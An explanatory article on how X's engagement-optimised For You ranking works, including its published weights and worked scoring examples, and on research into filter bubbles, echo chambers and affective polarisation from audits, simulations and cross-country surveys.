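# Filter bubbles, polarisation and the definition of harm in engagement-optimised social media feeds

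## How feed ranking works and how polarisation is measured

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that people see when they open an app such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X (Twitter until 2023). Early feeds mostly showed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. Most large platforms now order posts with a program that predicts how likely each user is to like, reply to, share, watch or otherwise react to each available post. The posts with the highest predicted likelihood go at the top. Engineers call these reactions "engagement" and the practice "engagement-optimised ranking".

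Critics have argued since around 2010 that ranking posts by engagement damages politics. Some say it mostly shows people opinions they already agree with. Others say it keeps showing people opponents who infuriate them, because anger produces replies. Sceptics of both claims answer that people sought out like-minded company and enjoyed arguing long before software helped them do either. There is also a harder, conceptual dispute over what it means for a feed to harm someone who keeps choosing to open it.

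All of these claims depend on what the ranking program does. X is the best social network to examine because it is the only major one that has published parts of its ranking code.

### One request, step by step

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's artificial-intelligence company, keeps a public copy of the code behind For You, X's default tab, in a GitHub repository named x-algorithm. The repository's guide, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, describes two sources of posts. A component named Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another, Phoenix, searches the posts of everybody else.

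For that search, Phoenix represents the user and each post as long lists of numbers. Training adjusts these lists until a user's numbers lie near those of posts the user would probably react to, and Phoenix then fetches the nearest posts as candidates. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned walkthrough of the August 2026 code whose author traced the program with the help of an AI model, explains that the user's list combines a lasting profile with recent activity. Somebody who starts replying to posts about immigration should therefore get more candidate posts on that subject, even without following anyone new.

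This stage produces a few thousand candidates, some of which are removed before scoring. The system throws out duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted, and posts containing words the user has muted, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of the same code. Antipov also gives a general cut-off at 48 hours of age, but according to the walkthrough, the age limit varies by candidate source.

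The ranking half of Phoenix then predicts how the user will respond to each candidate post. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which X's engineers adapted from Musk's Grok-1 language model. It takes the user's context and a candidate post and separately estimates the chance that the user will like the post, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, follow its author, mute the author, report the post, and so on. It also estimates quantities such as how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post. The walkthrough lists about sixty estimates in all. Phoenix's predictions for a post do not depend on the other candidates.

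Sixty predictions do not yet give an order. To get one, the system multiplies each prediction by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results:

**score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)**

The company gives positive weights to reactions it wants and negative weights to signs of displeasure. Each predicted probability is specific to one user and one post, so the same post gets a different score in each feed. The weighted sum does not include the number of likes a post already has, although that number may well influence the predictions.

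The system then makes several corrections. When the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, it compresses the result into a narrow range just above zero, below every post with a positive sum. It may lift one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth or sixteenth place to test how people respond. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, and does the same for replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. To keep one author from filling the screen, it multiplies the score of that author's second post by 0.625, the third by 0.4375 and the fourth by about 0.34. (The multiplier is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of the author's posts already ahead in the queue, so it never falls below a quarter.) Finally, it accepts some lower-scoring posts for the sake of variety, skipping posts that closely resemble others in the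 set. None of these corrections is based on political viewpoint, so a feed can satisfy the variety rule and still come entirely from one political side.

Fifty posts remain after ranking, and the user sees 35 of them. The extra posts allow for removals by a separate system, which then checks visibility and filters out some posts, such as those that classifiers have labelled as spam, abuse or hateful speech. By the walkthrough's count, 26 of these checks are switched off when the user follows the author, so the same post can reach a follower but be removed from everyone else's recommendations. The feed system inserts advertisements last and may move ordinary posts to keep the ads away from unsuitable ones.

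### Where the weights come from

The model learns the probabilities from data. People at the company choose the weights, and they have changed their minds often.

Twitter showed posts newest first until 2016, when it introduced a ranked timeline. Facebook had begun ranking its News Feed well before that, and in January 2018 it announced that the feed would now favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning exchanges between people, over passive reading and watching. The Wall Street Journal published the points system in 2021, using documents copied by the former employee Frances Haugen. A like counted for 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text for 5, and a substantial comment for 30, whether friendly or hostile. Further multipliers adjusted the points for how close the two people were.

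Twitter published much of the code for its ranking system on 31 March 2023, a few months after Musk bought the company. The system followed the outline above. According to Fortune (2023), the company's blog post described "candidate sourcing", scoring by a machine-learning model, and filters for things like blocked accounts. The code did not include the weights. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explained that engineers adjust them too often to keep them there, so Twitter had to release them separately. He considered them the most important part of the release, and the first engagement formula that any major platform had made public.

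*What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) examined the first version of the file within days. In that version, a like was worth half a retweet, a reply 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered 75 retweets. Jeff Allen, the former Facebook data scientist who had spotted the file, remarked that its emphasis on replies closely resembled Facebook's 2018 scheme. Twitter soon revised the file and lowered the weight of an ordinary reply to 13.5. A report had a weight of −369, a figure the newsletter helloai also gives.

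Those numbers still circulate as though they were current, but they describe a system that X has since replaced. X released the Grok-based ranker on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). The old ranker relied on hundreds of features that engineers designed by hand, such as measures of how often two accounts interact. X's engineers wrote that they had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and now used the transformer to estimate relevance from users' past behaviour. The January code came without numerical weights, and researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) said that it offered little of use to anyone studying the platform. An update on 15 May added a pipeline that outsiders could run from end to end, according to the notes in xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), but still did not include the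 weights.

X published the values on 13 August 2026, in a release that made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Antipov lists them at length, and the positive ones match those in a trade-press article, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026). X has kept adjusting them. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, lists the early December values in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. A dash in the table marks a value that these accounts do not give.

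| Predicted reaction | Twitter, 2023 (revised) | X, August 2026 | X, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | – |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | – | 20 | 20 |
| Reply that the author answers | 75 | – | – |
| Copying the post's link | – | 20 | 20 |
| Following the author | – | 4 | 4 |
| "Not interested" | – | −43.2 | −55.72 |
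| Blocking the author | – | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Muting the author | – | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will react in a given way. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large negative weight to affect the score. If it were exactly a thousand times less likely, the report term, with its weight of −234, would subtract 0.234 from a typical score for every 0.5 that the like term added. When the August weights appeared, people divided 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a comment to the code the next day to correct this.

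Narayanan was pleased to find that Twitter's 2023 formula had no term for time spent looking at a post, since people slow down for things they would never endorse. The 2026 formula does have one, which adds 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing. Taken at face value, ten predicted seconds add 0.04, as much as an eight-percentage-point rise in the chance of a like. According to the walkthrough, this equivalence should not be read as exact, because it depends on how the model scales its estimates.

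### Two posts and three sets of weights

A small example, with invented probabilities, shows how much hangs on these choices. Two posts compete for one place in a feed, both from accounts that the viewer follows. The first is a holiday photo. The model gives it a 0.20 chance of a like from this viewer, a 0.01 chance of a reply and a 0.0001 chance of a report. The second is an insult aimed at the other political party, with a 0.04 chance of a like, 0.05 of a reply and 0.0004 of a report. So the viewer is five times as likely to like the photo and four times as likely to report the insult. With the August 2026 weights, and leaving out every other reaction, the scores are:

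- Photo: 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 − 234 × 0.0001 = 0.127
- Insult: 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.05 − 234 × 0.0004 = 0.176

The insult scores highest, and nearly all of its score comes from the reply term. If it came from a stranger, the discount of 0.75 would reduce its score to 0.132, which would still be narrowly the highest.

With nothing changed about the viewer, the revised 2023 weights (0.5, 13.5 and −369) give the photo a score of 0.198 and the insult 0.547. The order is the same, but the insult's score is now far higher than the photo's, and it would also outrank many other posts.

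In July 2026, X introduced a boost for pairs of users who follow each other. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, said that without information about mutual follows, the replies had come to feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize" (Ammon News, *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground*, 2026). In the August code, the boost adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts by mutual follows, bringing it to 20. If the viewer and the photographer follow each other, the photo's score rises to 0.277 and it comes first. The engineers produced this result by changing one number for mutual follows, without having to define friendliness or detect insults.

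With August's weights for likes and reports, the insult ranks above the photo if a reply is worth more than about 3.8, and X had set the reply weight at 5. December's higher like weight raises that threshold to about 4.6. If the ordinary reply weight has stayed at 5, the insult still ranks first, with a score of 0.185 to the photo's 0.168.

The example leaves out most of the sixty predictions, and some of them could reverse the result. In August, the prediction that a viewer will tap "Not interested" has a weight of −43.2. If the viewer were only 0.12 percentage points more likely to tap it on the insult than on the photo, about one extra tap in 870 viewings, the photo would rank higher. A formula of this type can penalise hostility quite severely, provided that users show their displeasure with a button that lowers the post's score rather than by replying.

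X has recently begun to change the reply term. Mick describes labels that X's engineers added in November 2026 for posts written to attract replies. The system now checks for these labels when it builds a feed, and predicted replies to a labelled post are meant to count for nothing. In the example, the insult would then gain 0.02 from likes and lose 0.094 from reports, so its score would be negative and it would drop to the bottom of the queue.

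### The loop, and what published code leaves out

The ranking determines which posts users see, and so which posts they can react to. Their reactions then affect later predictions, both quickly and slowly. A reply enters the user's recent history and can change the feed within minutes. X may reuse a pool of scored posts for up to three minutes before gathering and scoring posts again, so a quick refresh can look much the same. If the viewer replies angrily to the insult, for example, the model's estimated probability of a reply to similar posts might rise from 0.05 to 0.08. With a weight of 5, that adds 0.15 to each of those posts' scores, which is more than the photo's total score. More slowly, engineers retrain the model on the pooled reactions of all users, so the new training data include habits that the old ranking encouraged.

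The ranking formula counts a reply the same way whatever mood prompted it. *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (24matins, 2026) reports on a study of 715 American X users, which found that replies above all raise the visibility of posts that provoke anger. People who post also learn what the formula rewards, and some write for it.

The loop also limits what anyone can learn by reading the code. Older ranking code contained explicit rules, and a reader could sometimes find one that favoured certain users. In 2023, for example, paying subscribers had their scores doubled among people who did not follow them and quadrupled among people who did. A system like Phoenix can learn a preference for some kind of post from the past reactions it trains on, without any explicit rule. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* calls it questionable whether releasing part of the code will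 bring clarity, first of all because the Grok model's role in prioritising posts is unclear. Narayanan had already argued in 2023 that data matter much more than code, because two models with different code and the same training data will usually behave more alike than two with the same code and different data. X supplies invented data for experiments. Publishing the real data would expose users' private behaviour.

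Even the visible rules give little information about how many people see a post. The subscriber bonus doubled or quadrupled a post's score, but the size of the audience also depends on what the post competes with and how its first viewers respond. Doubling the score could therefore produce less than twice the audience or far more. Only an experiment inside the platform could measure the bonus's effect on audience size.

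The public code may not be the code that X runs. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said in August that outsiders could run the ranker themselves. This lets them check that the published program works, but not which program and settings produced a particular user's feed. Mick had this problem with the labels for reply-fishing. The December release had every step leading up to the penalty switched on, but the public files did not include the final switch, so he could only guess that the penalty was live. Messing complained in 2023 that Twitter had opened its code around the time it raised the price of data access for researchers to about $500,000 a year, and that without data nobody outside could audit what the code did.

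The published weights show what X's engineers reward, and the arithmetic shows that modest changes to those weights can reorder a feed. Measurement is needed to establish whether real feeds are narrow or hostile, and whether that changes anyone's politics.

### What the words mean

The activist Eli Pariser popularised the term *filter bubble*, in a 2011 book of that name, for the narrowed view of the world produced by a program that selects content to suit the user. An *echo chamber* is a setting in which people mostly hear views like their own, whether a program or their own choices caused this. Someone who follows only socialists and reads their posts in strict chronological order is in an echo chamber but not a filter bubble. The difference matters for remedies, since switching off the ranking would do nothing for that person.

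Ranking can also widen what people see. A chronological feed contains only posts from accounts the user chose, whereas X's pipeline adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Whether those posts offer opposing views or more of the same depends on the predictions. Researchers usually test for a bubble by sorting news sources or accounts from left to right and measuring the share of posts in a person's feed that comes from that person's own side.

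*Polarisation* covers two conditions that often occur together but don't have to. Ideological polarisation is the distance between groups' positions on policy. To measure it, researchers survey people about issues such as taxes, immigration and abortion, and compare each group's average position. If one party's supporters average 2.8 on a seven-point left-right scale and the other's average 5.1, the distance is 2.3. Two parties may drift apart because individuals changed their minds or because people with unusual views for their party switched to the other one, and the averages alone don't show which happened.

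Affective polarisation is dislike of the opposing political side, usually relative to liking for one's own. Supporters of opposing parties might agree on every tax rate and still not want their children to marry each other. This measure is often more relevant to claims about hostile feeds than policy disagreement is, because a stream of insults could plausibly make people dislike their opponents more without changing their opinions on taxes.

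The standard measure of affective polarisation is the *feeling thermometer*. A survey asks respondents to rate a group, such as Democrats or Republicans, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 as neutral. Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 degrees. Some studies report this gap, while others report only the rating of the other party, and the two measures can give different results. If a feed makes people fonder of their own party without changing their view of the other, the gap grows but the rating of the other party stays the same. People also use the scale differently, so one person's 30 may be another's 45. This makes comparisons between individuals unreliable, but it is less of a problem when researchers compare large groups or the same people before and after.

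A change of two degrees, or of 0.2 on a seven-point scale, is hard to judge by itself, so researchers convert such changes into a common unit. The *standard deviation* (SD) is the usual spread of a measure across people. To calculate it, take each person's distance from the average, square it, average the squares and take the square root. When answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. The size of an effect is then:

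**effect in SDs = (average with the treatment − average without it) ÷ SD**

Suppose ratings of the opposing party have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, and people with an altered feed end up 2 degrees warmer than everyone else. That effect is 0.1 standard deviations, which on a bell curve would move a person from the median to about the 54th percentile. Nobody would notice a shift that small in a friend, but it may not be trivial for a whole country, given how many people use these platforms and for how many years.

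Detecting small effects also requires large samples. A simple experiment needs roughly 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.1 SD at the usual threshold for statistical significance, and four times as many for 0.05 SD. A study of a few hundred people that finds no significant effect may therefore have ruled out only large effects, and it has not shown that the effect is zero. The effect sizes that remain plausible are given by the 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study.

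Most of the evidence on feeds comes from audits and randomised field experiments. In an audit, researchers record what a ranked feed contains, either by running artificial accounts or by asking real users to share their screens or install a browser extension. They then compare it with a reference, usually the chronological feed the same user would have had. This measures *amplification*, which is how much more exposure a kind of post gets in the ranked feed than in the reference feed. An audit can establish that the ranking shows people more insults, but not how the insults affect them. In a randomised field experiment, researchers randomly assign real users to different feeds, for example ranked or chronological, for days or months and then survey both groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance can be attributed to the feed. However,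 such an experiment tests only the change the researchers made, for a limited time, on people who agreed to take part, while everyone around them kept the old feed.

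## Three accounts of what ranked feeds do to politics

Critics say that ranked feeds hide opposing views, or that they show those views in their most hostile form, and the two problems call for different remedies. Adding posts from the other side should help with the first but could make the second worse. If the sceptics are right that feeds are at most a minor cause of polarisation, adding them would hardly matter.

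### Isolation

Pariser's book opens with an example from a search engine rather than a feed. In spring 2010, while the Deepwater Horizon rig was leaking oil into the Gulf of Mexico, he asked two friends to search for "BP". Both were educated, left-leaning white women in the north-eastern United States. *Filter bubble* (Bruns, 2019) recounts that one got links about the spill on her first page of results, while the other got nothing about it except an advertisement from BP. Pariser objected partly to the lack of consent. Someone who buys a partisan newspaper chooses it knowing its slant, but nobody chooses a personalised page or can see what it leaves out. By 2015 he had extended the argument to Facebook, whose ranking, he wrote, would "tend to amplify news that your political compadres favor".

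The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had already explained why this might make people more extreme. In *Republic.com* (2001) and later books, he warned that people who can tailor their own news will shut themselves into what he came to call "information cocoons". Like-minded people who talk mainly to each other tend to become more extreme, because they hear mostly arguments for their own side and want the group's approval. In 2005 Sunstein and two colleagues gathered about sixty Colorado residents in small groups, liberals in Boulder and conservatives in Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards, most of the groups held more extreme views, and their members agreed with each other more.

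Together, the two arguments form a loop. A user reacts a little more to one side's posts, so the program shows more of them and opposing arguments disappear from the feed. The user's views then harden, which makes their next reactions more one-sided.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated a loop of this kind at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their imaginary user has an interest score for each of 100 items, which starts at random between −1 and 1. In each round a program shows the user five items. The chance of a click depends on the interest score μ:

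**chance of a click = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−μ)**

This gives a 50% chance of a click at a score of 0 and 62% at 0.5. For some items, a click raises the score by a small fixed step and a showing without a click lowers it by the same step. The size of the step varies between items, and for about half of all items a click reduces the user's interest instead. With a step of 0.01, an item that starts at 0.5 gains an average of 0.62 × 0.01 − 0.38 × 0.01 per showing, or about 0.0024. An item at −0.5 loses the same amount on average. The average gain grows as the score rises. If every showing changed the score by the average amount, the first item would take about 300 showings to go from 0.5 to 2, where the user clicks 88% of the time.

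Jiang and colleagues ran this for 5,000 rounds with five different programs. Four soon settled on about five items, which by then were also the user's strongest interests. The fifth chose items at random, and the user's tastes still drifted, but much more slowly. Better prediction made the problem worse. A program that knew exactly what the user was currently interested in narrowed those interests faster than two programs that had to learn from clicks and keep experimenting.

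Boredom or a steady supply of new items can stop the drift. In a simpler version of the model, interest settles at a stable level if people tire of what they like. When the researchers kept adding items to the pool, the programs that explored enough stopped narrowing the user's interests, but those that always served the best match found so far did not.

The constant supply of new posts in real feeds does not necessarily solve the problem. An "item" in the model can also be a category, such as posts that favour one party, and the number of parties does not grow with the number of posts, so every post in a feed can be new and still favour the same party. The simulation shows that small tastes can grow into strong ones if clicks reinforce them, but it has one user and no politics, so it cannot show that political tastes behave this way.

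Axel Bruns, a media scholar at Queensland University of Technology, doubts that the program could even begin, because he doesn't see how Facebook could identify a user's "compadres". He argues that most people's contacts are politically mixed, and that most people put up with political talk rather than enjoy it. A system like X's doesn't need to identify compadres, since it only has to place users near posts they would react to, but it does need political reactions to learn from. If Bruns is right about ordinary users, any political bubble should form mainly around the minority who engage with politics a lot. He suspects that Pariser and Sunstein, who belong to that minority, generalised from their own experience.

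### Provocation

Petter Törnberg, who studies digital media at the University of Amsterdam, disputes Pariser's and Sunstein's accounts. "The main problem is that we just aren't finding any echo chambers", he says in the university's *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think* (2022). He thinks people meet more political opponents online than offline, and that this polarises politics.

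His argument builds on an idea from 1950s sociology that a stable society has many conflicts, but they cut across each other. Two people who vote differently may support the same football team or attend the same church, so they are sometimes on the same side. The danger comes from *sorting*, when these divisions line up so that people who support the same team also tend to vote the same way.

Törnberg (2022), in *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting*, modelled how wider contact could produce such an alignment. Komuro (2025), in *The impact of digital media-driven affective polarisation on epidemic dynamics*, writes out the rules as equations in order to adapt them to the spread of disease. Every simulated person has a party, which never changes, and opinions on several topics, which can. At each step the program picks a person and draws up a list of possible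 contacts. Some come from the person's neighbours and the rest from the whole population, and a larger share from the whole population represents heavier use of digital media. The person chooses one contact and copies one opinion on which they differ. The choice depends on similarity:

**similarity = (c × same party + number of shared opinions) ÷ (c + number of topics)**

Here "same party" is 1 if two people share a party and 0 if they don't, and c sets how much party counts. The chance of choosing a contact is proportional to similarity raised to the power h, which sets how strongly people prefer others like themselves. Komuro uses five topics, h = 32 and c = 2, which makes a shared party count as much as two shared opinions.

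Suppose that a Republican in Mississippi agrees with a Democratic neighbour on four topics and with a Republican neighbour on one. The similarities are 4/7 and 3/7. Raising them to the 32nd power makes the Democrat about 10,000 times as likely to be chosen, so opinions spread locally across party lines. If the list also includes a Republican from Texas who agrees on three topics, that similarity is 5/7, and the Texan is more than 1,200 times as likely to be chosen as the Democratic neighbour. The Mississippian then copies one of the Texan's opinions, and may well drop one shared with the Democratic neighbour.

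After many thousands of such steps, when contact is mostly local, each district has its own mix of opinions, which supporters of both parties share, so a person's party reveals little about their views. With enough distant contact, Republicans everywhere copy Republicans and Democrats copy Democrats until each party has a single set of opinions. Törnberg measures this sorting as the average agreement within parties minus the average agreement between them. The score is around 0 when party and opinion are unrelated, and 1 when each party is uniform and the two share no opinions. It rises with distant contact if the preference for similar people is strong enough.

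The simulated population splits in two even though nobody insults anyone and every exchange makes two people more alike. The simulation also has no ranking. Recommendations from strangers, such as those in X's For You tab, would increase contact between distant people, but so would a chronological feed of faraway accounts. Taken alone, the model is an argument about social media in general, and engagement-optimised ranking is only one of the things that could drive the split.

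The score also measures how well party predicts opinion, not how much people dislike the other side. Törnberg relies on social psychology to connect the two. *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society*, an earlier paper that he co-wrote, cites research in which people divided themselves into "us" and "them" over trivial shared features. *The Rise of Affective Polarization*, which uses American survey data from 1952 to 2020, gives some support. It estimates that sorting by political attitudes can explain 53–63% of the increase in affective polarisation since 1980, while sorting by demographic group explains at most 2.5%. So sorting does seem to increase dislike, but more through people's political attitudes than through their demographic groups.

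Other models produce sorting under different assumptions. In *Attraction by pairwise coherence explains the emergence of ideological sorting*, sorting appeared only when people who preferred similar others also favoured members of their own side whose opinions fitted together politically.

Ranking can promote hostility. Törnberg told Hendrix (2022), in *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to "Maelstrom" of Societal Division*, that platforms competing for attention push the parties into contact and highlight their strongest disagreements. X's formula shows how this can happen, since a reply adds to a post's score whether it is friendly or furious.

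The sociologist Chris Bail argues in *Breaking the Social Media Prism* (2021) that social media distorts people's picture of each other. A small number of extreme users write much of the political content, partly because attacking opponents wins them status among allies. Moderates go quiet to avoid abuse. Each side then takes the other's loudest members as typical and clings harder to its own identity. The psychologist William Brady adds that people whose outrage earns likes and shares learn to express more of it, and that readers tend to overestimate how angry the writers were.

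On this view, contact with opponents does not reduce polarisation when ranking favours contact that is likely to provoke. Törnberg points out that Facebook responded to criticism after the 2016 election by trying to increase interaction between the parties, which may have intensified the conflict.

Two recent simulations model hostility directly. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* (Nettasinghe, Percus and Lerman, 2025) found that a society polarises whenever dislike of the other side outweighs liking for one's own. *What Contributes to Affective Polarization in Networked Online Environments?* (Vedam, Mukerjee and Bhattacharya, 2025) simulated people who respond differently to news depending on whether it favours their own party or the other, and found that this difference was the main accelerator of hostility. Contrary to what Sunstein would expect, politically balanced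 populations polarised more, because news travelled further through them.

Both results depend on the initial strength of the hostility, which modellers have to assume. *In-party love spreads more efficiently than out-party hate in online communities* reports that loyalty spreads more efficiently than hostility. If that holds generally, the provocation account is wrong about which emotion is the main driver.

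### Minor cause

The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro reasoned that if the internet drives polarisation, the people who use it most should have polarised most. In *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization* (2017), they combined eight survey measures of polarisation among American adults into an index. From 1996 to 2016, polarisation grew most in the groups least likely to use the internet and social media. It grew more among people over 65 than among those aged 18–39, both on the index and on seven of the eight measures. In a simple model fitted to the age groups, the internet accounted for only a small share of the rise.

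Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2024), in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, assembled 149 surveys from twelve wealthy democracies, covering about four decades. In 1978 the average American partisan rated their own party 27.4 points above the other on the feeling thermometer. By 2020 the gap was 56.3 points. The American trend, 5.6 points a decade, was the steepest of the twelve. Polarisation also rose in Switzerland, France, Denmark, Canada and New Zealand, but it fell in the other six countries, including by 3 points a decade in Sweden and 3.7 in Germany. Since Swedes and Germans also went online during this period, the internet cannot be enough by itself to increase polarisation.

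Countries where more people started reading news online did not polarise noticeably faster. The trend was most clearly associated with polarisation among politicians. In an earlier version with nine countries, Boxell and colleagues concluded that causes particular to the United States, such as partisan cable news and racial divisions, fit the pattern better than the internet did. They are more cautious in the published paper, because twelve countries are too few to separate causes that change together.

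The timing of polarisation can be read as evidence for or against blaming digital media. American polarisation was growing long before social media feeds existed, by 2.8 points a decade before 2000. Since 2000 it has grown by 9.3 points a decade, and polarisation has also trended upwards in every other country studied except Britain and Germany, although most of the upward trends are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The American figure after 2000 rests on only five surveys, and the economists' dividing year is four years before Facebook existed. Even so, an acceleration is what we would expect to see if digital media were to blame.

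The age comparison has a more basic weakness, which is that it cannot detect an effect that reaches young and old equally. Gentzkow himself raises the problem in *Is Social Media to Blame?*, where he notes that social media might polarise the young, who then influence older relatives, or might change what television shows to everyone. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of the young and 20% of the old use social media, and that using it adds 5 points to a person's polarisation. Suppose it also makes politicians and broadcasters more hostile, which adds 10 points for everybody, online or not. The young gain 4 + 10 = 14 points on average and the old 1 + 10 = 11. If cable news then adds 6 points among the old alone, their total gain is 17 and they have polarised more than the young, even though social media caused 11 of those 17 points.

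Some evidence supports the route through politicians. After Facebook began rewarding comments and reshares in 2018, a Polish party told the company's researchers that the change had led it to shift from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, according to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal published. The economists reply, in a research brief for the Cato Institute, that such indirect effects would have to be quite large compared with the direct one for the internet to be the main driver. In the example above they are twice the direct effect on a user, but nobody has measured the real ratio.

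Broader research also tends to count against the sceptics. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* found that most studies associate heavier use with more polarisation, and the causal studies largely agreed. But neither the review's finding nor the age comparison isolates the effect of ranking, since someone who reads partisan websites all day is a heavy internet user even if they never open a feed.

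Bruns reaches a similar conclusion to the economists by a different argument. He thinks that critics wrongly treat gathering with like-minded people as isolation from everyone else. Supporters of a cause do gather online, but a bubble would require them to avoid other people as well, and large platforms keep mixing colleagues, relatives and fellow hobbyists in one place. Even extremists follow their opponents' news. Bruns cites a finding that readers of white supremacist sites were more likely than ordinary news readers to visit the New York Times. They read it to confirm what they already thought of their opponents, so the filtering that matters is in how they interpret what they read. He also thinks that the bubble metaphor is convenient for politicians and journalists, who can blame software when voters stop listening to them.

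This damages the isolation account much more than the provocation account. Bruns suggests that polarisation may persist because people are so well connected and can see their differences so easily, which is close to Törnberg's position. Törnberg objects when Facebook executives cite the weak evidence for filter bubbles as though it cleared social media of all blame. That evidence rules out one mechanism but not the others.

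### What each account predicts

The accounts differ on what an audit should find in a feed and on what should happen to people when researchers change it.

| | Isolation | Provocation | Minor cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to the other side | Lower in the ranked feed than in a chronological one | Common, but mostly hostile | Mainly a result of whom users follow and what they click |
| Content that ranking amplifies | Posts the user agrees with | Attacks and outrage, including posts the user dislikes | Mostly what users already seek out |
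| Attitudes after adding opposing posts | More moderate | No better, or worse if the posts are hostile | Little change |
| Attitudes after removing hostile posts | Little change | Warmer towards opponents | Little change |
| Attitudes after a switch to a chronological feed | More moderate, if the user follows a mixed set of accounts | Warmer, if the new feed is less hostile | Little change |

The effects should also show up on different measures. If Sunstein is right, breaking a bubble should first narrow policy differences between groups. If Bail and Törnberg are right, calmer feeds should mainly raise feeling-thermometer ratings of the other party.

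A finding of no change is harder to interpret. The sceptics predict it, but it could also occur if feeds cause damage by influencing politicians and television, since changing one person's feed doesn't change either. It is also consistent with Törnberg's sorting model. A user who switches to a chronological feed but still follows accounts from all over the country has nearly as much contact with distant people as before, and a few weeks may be too short to undo an alignment that took years to form.

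## Does ranking cut people off from opposing views, and does that polarise them?

The isolation account claims that ranking removes opposing views from people's feeds and that people become more extreme as a result. Either claim could be true without the other. Ranking might hide every conservative article from a lifelong socialist without changing that person's politics. Or one-sided feeds might well polarise people, but be one-sided mainly because of whom people follow rather than ranking.

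The claim about exposure also depends on what a feed is compared with. A feed with half its posts from the user's own side is narrow compared with the country's news as a whole, but it may be broader than what the user's friends posted. Much of the disagreement among researchers comes from comparing feeds with different things.

### Friends, ranking and clicks on Facebook

Facebook researchers Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) published an early large-scale study, *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*. They studied 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles, and tracked 226,000 news articles that circulated on the site between July 2014 and January 2015. They scored each article by the average politics of the people who shared it, so an article shared mostly by conservatives counted as conservative whatever it argued. They then measured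 how much of the news came from the opposing side at each step between a friend's post and a click. The percentages below are from their summary for Facebook's research site, *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (2015).

| News from the opposing side, as a share of all news | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| If articles came from random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by the user's friends | 23% | 34% |
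| Seen in the ranked feed | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked | 20% | 29% |

For liberals, the biggest drop in exposure to opposing news came before any ranking, because their friends shared only about half as much of it as a random set of users would have. Ranking then reduced the share of opposing news by about one percentage point for both liberals and conservatives. It made liberals 8% less likely to see an opposing article that a friend had shared than an agreeable one, and conservatives 5% less likely. Among the articles they saw, after adjusting for position on screen, liberals were 6% less likely to click on an opposing article than an agreeable one, and conservatives were 17% less likely.

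Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's own choices narrowed their news more than Facebook's ranking did. That is true of conservatives, but by these figures ranking narrowed what liberals read slightly more than their own clicks did.

Choice and ranking are also harder to separate than the table suggests. Facebook's ranking took account of which sites a user had clicked on before, and Facebook suggests friends as well as ranking their posts. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), written after he had left the company, Messing accepts that the 2015 conclusion ignored friend suggestions. The 2015 sample was also unusual, since only 9% of American users stated their politics.

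González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, went much further, with data on 208 million American users around the 2020 election. Facebook's software estimated everyone's politics, so nobody had to state them, and the data covered posts from Pages and Groups as well as friends. The researchers calculated a segregation score:

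**segregation = conservative share of the audience for the average link that conservatives see − the same share for the average link that liberals see**

The score is 0 if both sides see the same links and 1 if no link reaches both. Segregation was high. It was higher among the links that appeared in users' feeds than among those they could have seen, and higher still among the links they reacted to. Axios' *New research suggests Facebook algorithm doesn't drive polarization* (2023) quotes the researchers as writing that segregation was far higher than studies of web browsing had found.

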